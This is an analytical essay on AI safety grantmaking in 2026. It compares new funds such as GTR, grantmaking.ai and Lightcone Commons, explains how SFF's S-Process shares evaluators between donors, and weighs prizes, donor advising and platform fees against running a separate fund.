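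Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year. His foundation has supported groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, since 2023, so only the increase in his giving is new money. The fund opened in September 2026, so it is too early to judge its grants.

The OpenAI Foundation is much larger, but has published less about its AI safety grants. Manifund, citing the news site Inside Philanthropy, says the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes by late September and had paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts all approved agreements, whether or not they have been paid. As with the FTX Future Fund, grantees may not yet have received the money committed to them.

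The Hewlett Foundation, an older American donor, more clearly comes from outside the field. In July 2026 it announced a five-year, $100 million programme on security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). It had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants to institutions including Stanford's Hoover Institution, and planned another $10 million in 2026. The $100 million averages $20 million a year, about 1% of what the thirteen main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The foundation emphasises near-term dangers, such as AI-enabled attacks on power grids and hospitals, so less of the money may go to research on AI systems that escape human control.

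Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Part of the fund will pay for experts from Mercor's own platform, and that part is worth less than cash to a group that doesn't need them.

### A round that ran out of money

The 2026 round at grantmaking.ai offers the best recent evidence that small projects still lack money. Anton Makiievskyi funded it with $1 million. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced that applications were open from 29 June and that all decisions were planned by 28 July. The organisers screened out 143 of the 581 applications and the reviewers endorsed 91, but the money paid for only 33 projects.

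At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the round's average of about $30,000 a grant would have cost about another $1.8 million, or about 0.1% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026. *We're building grantmaking.ai* had predicted such a gap, arguing that large funders are best suited to large grants and to people they already know. The field can have plenty of money overall but very little for a $30,000 project whose founder has no connections.

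But some of the endorsed projects might have been rejected after closer examination. Reviewers endorsed 16% of the applications to grantmaking.ai. In the FTX Future Fund's open call, first reviewers thought 20% of applications deserved fairly close consideration. The fund rejected 82% of those applications, even though it had plenty of money. An endorsement at grantmaking.ai may be a stronger judgement than a first reviewer's rating, but a low acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that a fund is short of money.

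Scott Alexander's ACX Grants, a programme that supports many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. He explained in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that some good ideas missed out because he lacked money, could not evaluate them deeply enough, or had a conflict of interest. A new donor would help with the lack of money, more grantmakers could do the deeper evaluation, and a separate fund could take the ideas where he had a conflict.

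The organisers of the grantmaking.ai round allowed only 29 days from opening applications to making decisions, but the LTFF had already reported a median response time of 29 days in April 2023. Someone who applied on 13 July, the last day for a guaranteed priority review, could expect to wait about two weeks. An existing fund can also offer faster grants if its managers let other people decide. SFF does this through regrantors, whose combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

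Before the round, the organisers wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that they wanted to continue if it went well. They published a retrospective in August, but had not announced a second round by November.

### How the funds compare

The table applies the four questions to these funds. It leaves out Mercor's fund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund, which had published few or no results by November 2026.

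| Fund | New money? | Projects others missed? | Speed of decisions | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund (2022) | Yes, but grantees returned some | Staff had not known of most regrants | 3 days for regrants, about 2 weeks for the open call | Closed in 2022 |
| Lightspeed Grants (2023) | Largely Tallinn's | Unclear | 2 weeks for early grants, about 2 months for the rest | Stopped after one round |
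| Manifund (2023) | Unclear | Yes, including Timaeus | Days | Growing |
| Foresight Institute (2023) | Unclear | Unclear | About 3 months | Active, with a wider scope |
| Nonlinear Network (2023) | Unclear | Unclear | No figures | Unclear |
| Meta Charity Funders (2023) | Unclear | Unclear | No figures | Unclear |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (2023) | Unclear | Yes, in technical research | Aims to be fast, no figures | Growing |
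| Frontier Model Forum's fund (2023) | Yes, from AI companies | Unclear | No figures | Apparently winding down |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) | Unclear | No published grants | No figures | Gives through Lightcone Commons |
| Navigation Fund | Announced, apparently never given | None known | No figures | No sign of the AI safety money |
| Astralis | Unclear | Yes, in Asia and Europe | No figures | Growing |
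| BlueDot's grants (2026) | Partly, but much is Coefficient's | Probably, among beginners | 5 to 12 days | Growing |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (2026) | Yes, beyond Beckers's earlier giving | Too early to tell | Aims to reply in 21 days | Newly open |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes | No published AI safety grants | No figures | Hiring |
| Hewlett's programme (2026) | Yes, partly for other technologies | Too early to tell | No figures | Newly open |
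| grantmaking.ai (2026) | Unclear | Probably, among small projects | About a month | No second round announced |

The clearest cases of new money are the FTX Future Fund, the Frontier Model Forum's fund, GTR, the OpenAI Foundation and Hewlett. All five began with a donor. Manifund, Lightspeed, BlueDot and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund began with people who wanted to make grants in a new way and then had to raise the money. Most of the best evidence that new funders find neglected projects comes from this second group. A founder without a donor should therefore expect to add more by choosing grants than by raising money.

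Of the eight funds that opened in 2023, only Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund have clearly grown as AI safety grantmakers. The others did not necessarily run out of good projects to fund. Lightspeed received requests for 15 times as much money as it gave away, and stopped partly because nobody would pay its running costs. The two that grew did so partly because money for the whole field grew quickly in those years, and Coefficient more than doubled its giving in 2026.

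The new funds are faster than Coefficient, which allows up to three months for its open calls. Much of the difference comes from the size of the grants. A fund can decide on $3,000 in five days because a mistake costs little. Decisions on multi-million-dollar grants would be a fairer comparison, but Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation haven't published how long theirs take.

### What would grantees have done without the money?

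Fast Grants, a fund for COVID-19 research, asked its grantees this question. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, came up with the fund during a five-minute phone call in March 2020 (Fortune, 2023). They worried that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was moving too slowly. They decided on their first batch of applications over Easter weekend (Research Money, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, 2021).

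In the survey, 64% of respondents said their work would not have happened without a Fast Grant, and 32% said the grant had accelerated it by a few months. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) gives the example of SalivaDirect, a saliva test from Yale. Its developers could not get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion. In May 2020, the University of California, Berkeley, said the NIH had not yet approved any of the university's many pandemic proposals.

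These examples make the 64% more believable, but it is still self-reported. The people who ran the survey had paid the respondents and might pay them again. A grateful scientist may exaggerate how much the grant mattered, and one who never looked for other funding can't know whether it was available. If a quarter of those who said their work would not have happened were wrong, the figure would fall to 48%. Without the grant, the scientists would also have done other research, so even a correct answer doesn't show how much value the grant added.

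A new fund also has an unusual advantage in an emergency when the main public funder moves slowly. AI safety applicants in 2026 can try at least six funders, so fewer of their projects probably depend on any one of them. The displacement estimate from SFF's grant records is also rough, but it doesn't rely on grantees' opinions of their funder.

The Fast Grants survey also shows how a new fund can help scientists who already have money. Of the respondents, 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their existing funding freely. Another fund with a long application and narrow spending rules would not solve either problem.

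AI safety funders could get better evidence by following the projects they reject. Readers of the FTX Future Fund's update suggested choosing some grants at random, or comparing projects just above the funding bar with those just below it. The projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but didn't fund could serve as a comparison group, and most of the applications are public. If many of these projects soon found money elsewhere, the 33 winners probably would have too.

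Comparing how the projects fared later would be less conclusive. If 60% of the 33 funded projects and 40% of 58 unfunded ones were still running after a year, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 21 points. The reviewers may also have chosen the strongest projects, which would make the grants look more useful than they were. Several funds would need to pool their results to distinguish a moderate benefit from chance.

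Few of the funds publish what became of their grants. BlueDot's public list had 851 entries when the fund had made 1,181 Rapid Grants, and a list of recipients doesn't show what they achieved. ACX Grants has published updates on projects after one to three years, but even these can be hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes election reform in Seattle, where voters narrowly approved a new system. The writer could not say whether it would be better or worse than the old one, or which measure would show the difference.

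Funds that fail quietly are also easy to miss. Lightspeed's history is public because Habryka answered a question about it, and the Future Fund's because its collapse made the news. Someone who tried to start a fund in 2023 and never found a donor may have left no public trace. The surviving funds therefore make a new founder's chances look better than they are.

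## What can a donor do besides starting a fund or giving to an existing one?

Donors who are put off by the odds facing new funds have options besides giving to Coefficient Giving. They can share evaluators with other donors, add money to a selection process that someone else already runs, take advice on individual grants, or offer a prize. Each option takes less work than setting up a fund but gives up something that a separate fund could provide.

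### How the S-Process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons both let donors share evaluators through the S-Process. The name is short for "Simulation Process", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the version at Lightcone Commons, which works roughly like this:

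1. Evaluators read the applications and rank the projects by how much good more money would do at each.
2. Each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and in what proportion.
3. An algorithm works out the grants. If several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.
4. The funders, who still control their own money, decide what to pay.

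Suppose funders P and Q have $150,000 each. Three projects need $100,000 each and could do little with more. Evaluators A and B both score how much good $100,000 would do at each project. P uses only A's scores, while Q averages A's and B's.

| Project | A's score | B's score | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Policy campaign | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Training course | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |

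If P and Q gave without talking to each other, both would fund the research group first. It would receive $200,000, twice what it can use, and the campaign and the course would get $50,000 each. Under the S-Process, P and Q each pay $50,000 to the research group. P gives its other $100,000 to the campaign and Q gives the same amount to the course, so all three projects get what they need.

Splitting the cost also gives funders less reason to wait for somebody else to pay, though it doesn't remove that reason completely. P could still pretend not to care about the research group, leave Q to pay the full $100,000, and keep $50,000 for something else.

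Two donors can use the same evaluators and still support different work. Jaan Tallinn supplied 54% of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, but his share of individual grants varied widely. According to the fund's list, he pays 92% of the $2.98 million for Oath Technologies and 2% of the $1.02 million for Dovetail, and Dustin Moskovitz pays the rest of both. Tallinn alone supports the evaluation group METR, with up to $2.2 million.

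The S-Process mainly saves evaluators' time. Twelve part-time evaluators judged the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in each of the last three years. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the 2024 round distributed $19.9 million, and the 2026 round is expected to distribute $63.6 million. That would raise the amount per evaluator from about $1.7 million to $5.3 million. SFF also distributed at least as much as it forecast in every round from 2019 to 2024, which suggests that its donors can give more at short notice without hiring anyone.

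The drawback is that evaluators can't look closely at most projects. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated for SFF several times, worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Donors can use the evaluations in that post for free. He advises anyone making a large donation from his list to do research in proportion to the sum, and small donors not to spend more time checking than it is worth.

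### Who has the last word in a shared round?

SFF's 2026 main round was the first it had run for more than one funder. Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which operates the process. In September he said the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, according to Manifund. SFC had also declined to handle some grants that the evaluators recommended.

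The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains why the company, SFC, created the panel. SFC holds itself responsible for the effects of grants it helps to make, so it may refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the likely harm outweighs the benefit. It wanted opinions on disputed proposals from groups working in the same area, and it invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. SFC at first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. It later said that the panel only gives advice and that the mistake came from confusion inside the company.

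The panel's members comment in confidence. SFC normally tells evaluators how many organisations were for or against a grant, but not which ones. Confidentiality lets a group criticise a colleague's project honestly, but also lets it criticise a competitor's project without having to defend its view. Applicants can't find out which happened.

Three days after announcing the results on 30 September, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because it found some of his public statements objectionable. He had already received an early grant, but the funders will not pay the rest. SFF has not ruled out all controversial work, since it still recommends about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

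A donor who joins SFF is therefore relying on SFC as well as on the evaluators. SFC's power to refuse grants gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, since one enthusiastic evaluator can't get a harmful project funded alone. But a refusal applies to every donor in the round, so a rejected project gets no money from any of them unless one gives to it directly. SFC expects to refuse more grants, and to consult the panel more often, if AI causes more disorder.

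Donors may also be surprised by where the money goes. SFF expected to give $2 million to $4 million through its "freedom" track but gave $31.2 million, more than through any other track. The main track received $13.5 million and the "fairness" track $8.0 million. Another $10.4 million went through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which, judging by its name, seems to average several evaluators' opinions. Funders choose which evaluators to follow, so the result partly reflects what Tallinn and Moskovitz wanted. Applicants who chose a track by its published budget could not have known how the money would be divided.

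### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons offers donors the same kind of process with fewer restrictions. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka promises no vetoes on what evaluators may recommend. The platform handles payments and legal checks for grants to charities, companies and individuals. One of the few first-round grants made public by 1 November was $275,000 for the prediction-market company Manifold Markets.

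Applying to *Lightcone Commons* should also be simpler than applying to SFF. SFF guarantees an application a place in its round only if one of its regrantors has approved an early grant to the project. The *Lightcone Commons* organisers said in the discussion under the launch post that they intended to drop this requirement. Manifund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past SFF rounds had received an early grant, so projects that no regrantor likes rarely get in.

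Donors pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators on top of their grants, with discounts for large sums. The platform would receive at most $1.35 million on the $45 million expected in the first round. If donors keep using the platform, its fees should prevent the shortage of operating funds that ended Lightspeed Grants.

Paying evaluators a percentage of the money that follows their recommendations could affect their judgement. If they earn 2% of it, they earn more when rich funders choose them. This rewards a reputation for good judgement, but also telling rich funders what they already believe. A fixed payment, such as the $20,000 that each Lightspeed evaluator received, avoids this problem but gives evaluators no reward for taking on more work.

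Donors to Lightcone Commons can join or leave at any time and promise nothing in advance. This makes it easy for a cautious donor to try the platform, but applicants can't know how much money a round will have. Tallinn reduced that uncertainty by offering $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount. This gave other donors a reason to join until their contributions reached $10 million, but not afterwards.

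By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and published a report on the round. The second round is due to close in mid-December. Habryka hopes to hold rounds every month from early 2027 and to reach decisions in two to three weeks on average. That would be much faster than SFF's five months, but monthly rounds would require fifteen part-time evaluators to find time for the work all year.

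### Paying for more of somebody else's grants

A donor can avoid even the work of choosing evaluators by adding money to a programme that already selects projects. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. OpenAI said its money would not create a new programme or influence which projects the institute chose, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

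OpenAI's contribution, roughly 22% of the total, brought the Alignment Project's funding to more than £27 million (about $34 million). The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert advice. At those sizes, OpenAI's money would pay for between 6 and 120 projects.

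A donor can add money to a government grant program and let officials choose the projects. This takes almost no staff on the donor's side, and researchers don't have to fill in another application. It also helps with the conflict of interest that arises when an AI company pays for safety research. The officials still know who the backers are, but a backer such as OpenAI can't reject a proposal because it dislikes the likely findings.

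The value of adding money to a grant programme depends on how many good proposals it has left unfunded. The extra money goes to the projects just below the existing budget's cutoff, so it is an excellent use of money if those projects are nearly as good as the winners. But if the reviewers had already funded everything they thought worthwhile, the donor pays for projects they ranked low. A donor can ask how many approved proposals went unfunded in the last round.

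The donor also adds no new judgement, so a second donor to the Alignment Project will miss whatever its reviewers miss. A government-run research programme is unlikely to fund a group that campaigns against government policy.

### Handing over a whole programme

Funders can save time by giving up work that another organisation does better. Coefficient Giving did this in September 2026, when it transferred its career transition grants to BlueDot Impact.

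This mainly saves Coefficient's grantmakers time. BlueDot's career grants have averaged $59,000, and a Coefficient grantmaker who moves $30 million a year would have to make about 500 grants of that size, or ten a week. BlueDot also meets many potential applicants through its courses, so it may know more about them than Coefficient's staff would learn from an application form.

BlueDot can refer the best projects it funds to larger funders. According to Manifund, BlueDot's Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 fund a new project's first 6 to 12 months, and recipients can get introductions to funders including Coefficient and Longview. The small funder does the early sorting, and the large one spends its time on projects that already have some results.

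The transfer may have left some applicants with one funding decision instead of two, if Coefficient and BlueDot would both have considered them. With the 60% chance of approval used earlier for a good project, losing one of two independent funders would cut the chance of at least one approval from 84% to 60%, though it would also reduce the risk of a bad grant.

BlueDot also has to manage the extra work while it grows quickly. In October its chief executive said it had gone from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within another year. Most of its staff run courses or do other work unrelated to grants, so these figures don't measure how many people will judge grants.

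### Getting advice on each grant

Donors who want to approve every grant themselves can hire or consult an adviser. Longview Philanthropy looks for advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year, and its private funds accept donors who give more than $100,000. Coefficient offers advice to people giving over $250,000 a year and is expanding that work. On 30 October 2026 it announced Joe Huston as head of its advisory practice.

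A donor with $60,000 has too little to use any of these services but could join Lightcone Commons, which asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round. Smaller donors can use Manifund or the published lists.

A donor who gets advice from an existing grantmaker doesn't have to hire staff, but the advice takes up the grantmaker's time. It takes less time when the adviser can reuse old work. If Coefficient has investigated a conservative policy group that Good Ventures then declined to fund, it can recommend the group to an outside donor and add a grant with perhaps a few hours of work. A donor who only wants to fund research in Brazil would need a new investigation, which might take weeks. That would make Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers slightly worse, unless the donor paid for more advisers and Coefficient could find them.

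Judging by Longview's figures, donor advising can grow fast. Longview directed more than $60 million to AI work in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Its Frontier AI Fund, for donors who would rather pool their money, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

A donor who relies on an adviser doesn't judge grants very independently. The donor can reject grants they dislike, but rarely hears about projects the adviser never considered. Two advisers with different views would help with that, but would mean more meetings and some duplicated work.

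### Do prizes need fewer grantmakers?

Supporters of prizes argue that donors can give more money through prizes without adding staff, which is harder with grants. A fund that doubles its grant spending has to investigate about twice as many projects unless it makes each grant larger, but a donor who doubles a prize from $10 million to $20 million doesn't need more judges. Strangers can also compete, so the donor doesn't have to know in advance who is capable of winning.

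The usual example of a prize is the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to send a reusable crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered, and they are thought to have spent more than $100 million in total before one won in 2004. The later Google Lunar X Prize expired without a winner.

When a prize draws ten dollars of effort for each dollar of prize money, someone else has to cover the rest. The field gains work if the prize attracts engineers who had never thought about AI safety. But if it attracts existing safety researchers, whose time is already scarce, most of them will spend months on entries that earn nothing. People without savings or an employer may be unable to compete, because the money comes only at the end.

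Judging a prize can take a lot of labour. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, offered money for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. It drew nearly 100 submissions, and a panel divided $250,000 between eight winners, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. That is about $2,500 per submission, not much more than the $1,721 per application in grantmaking.ai's round, so SafeBench probably needed almost as many readers per dollar as an ordinary grant programme.

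The judges did have the advantage of trying finished benchmarks, whereas a grantmaker has to guess whether an applicant can build a good one. The entrants, rather than the funder, took on the risk that a benchmark would turn out badly. If each submission took 200 hours, the prize paid $12.50 per hour of work. Many entrants may have had salaries and built their benchmarks for other reasons, in which case they lost little by entering, but the competition also had little effect on what they built.

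The Corrigibility Research Fund awards prizes for research that is already complete. It had awarded $75,000 by the end of September 2026. These prizes can encourage later work if researchers expect more of them, but a prize can't be the reason an earlier paper exists.

### Can a donor specify a safety result?

A prize needs a clear test for winning. Judges can easily check whether a spacecraft has reached a given height, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an advanced AI system is safe. A prize for passing a particular test would encourage teams to train a system for that test, and the system might still behave dangerously in other situations. If judges decide case by case instead, the donor again needs experts to evaluate the work.

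The Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest prize avoids part of the problem by paying for an event, the start of inspections between leading AI companies. The prize is $5 million to $20 million. Independent supervisors would oversee the inspections, and another company would assist. Inspectors would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI system getting out of its test environment. The fund says Tallinn will put in at least $5 million and add up to $5 million more at a rate of 1 to 2, which seems to mean $1 for every $2 from other funders. In that case, $10 million from others would bring the prize to its $20 million maximum.

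An outsider can confirm that an inspection happened more easily than they can judge its quality or confirm that an AI system is safe. Two companies could collect the prize for a friendly visit that found nothing, unless SFF checks how much access the inspectors had. That check takes skilled people, but far less work than investigating 100 grants.

The size of the prize also matters less to an AI company than to a charity. Even $20 million is about 0.001% of Anthropic's value at its stock-market listing, so a company is unlikely to open its systems to a competitor for the money alone. The prize could still pay the people who negotiate and supervise an inspection. SFF will also consider grants for groups preparing an inspection, which helps those that can't afford to work for months on the chance of a prize.

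Prizes suit AI safety best where anyone can easily check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, a repeat of a published experiment, or a way to break a supposedly secure system. For work such as training researchers or advising governments, donors would have to reward a rough substitute for what they want, and applicants would learn to produce that instead.

### Separating ideas from the people who carry them out

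Another proposal is meant to save time within ordinary grantmaking. Today an applicant usually has to notice a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, and show that they are the right person to lead it. A person may be very good at one of these tasks and poor at the others. A grantmaker who receives a clever plan from a weak manager has to reject it or find someone else to run it.

Under the proposal, specialists would write the plans and capable founders would choose from them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already works this way. It publishes project plans for preparing the world for advanced AI, pays $10,000 for each one, and doesn't require the writer to run the project. It then helps find a leader and donors. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full-time to find and plan neglected projects, and SFF recommended $2.8 million for it in 2026. Coefficient's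 Project Tailwind and BlueDot's list of missions also invite founders to take up other people's ideas, though the first ten missions all concern biosecurity.

Planning is cheap compared with running an organisation. As an invented example, 50 plans at $10,000 each cost $500,000. If good founders take up five of them, each match costs $100,000, while a new organisation may need $2 million or more. Publishing a plan also lets other funders use it.

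The proposal helps less if founders are scarcer than ideas. Luke Muehlhauser's account of gaps that drew no good applicants suggests that founders are often scarcer, in which case more plans would mean more projects with nobody to run them. A founder who takes on someone else's plan may also know less about the problem than the plan's author, and may give up sooner when the plan fails. Holding back part of the author's payment until a capable founder adopts the plan would discourage plans that nobody can carry out.

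### When is a separate fund cheaper than a platform?

Running costs are the easiest part of the choice to calculate. Suppose two staff and their expenses cost $500,000 a year, and a platform charges 5% of the money granted. The two cost the same when:

0.05 × annual grants = $500,000

Annual grants are then $10 million.

| Annual grants | Cost of the two-person fund | Cost of the platform |
|---|---|---|
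| $2M | $500,000 (25%) | $100,000 (5%) |
| $10M | $500,000 (5%) | $500,000 (5%) |
| $20M | $500,000 (2.5%) | $1,000,000 (5%) |

If a discount lowered the fee to 3%, the donor would have to give almost $17 million a year before the fund became cheaper.

A fund that grows will also need more staff, so a better test for a large fund is how much it grants per staff member. If each staff member costs $250,000 a year, a separate fund is cheaper than paying a 5% fee when it grants more than $5 million per staff member a year. The thirteen main funders expect to average about $13 million per person in 2026. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund expect about $4 million because they make small grants. On cost alone, a donor who wants to make small grants to beginners is therefore better off looking for a platform or an existing fund before hiring anyone.

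But the quality of the grants matters more than these costs. At $10 million a year, choosing grants that achieve 5% more per dollar is worth as much as saving the full $500,000. Nobody knows whether full-time staff or part-time evaluators choose better, and the difference could easily exceed 5% in either direction. Full-time staff can spend months persuading a founder to start something, which evaluators with other jobs seldom can.

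The calculation also includes the two staff members' salaries but not the work they would have done elsewhere. If each would otherwise have granted $30 million at Coefficient, and Coefficient can't replace them, their fund has to make up for $60 million of delayed grants. The platform's fee includes legal checks and payments, which a new fund may have to buy separately. A donor can also lose a platform at short notice, as Lightspeed's donors did after one round.

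A fund's costs are harder to cut than a platform's fee if the donor becomes poorer. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. If a donor with AI shares cut annual grants from $20 million to $4 million after such a fall, the fund's two staff would still cost $500,000, or 12.5% of the grants, while the platform's fee would fall from $1 million to $200,000.
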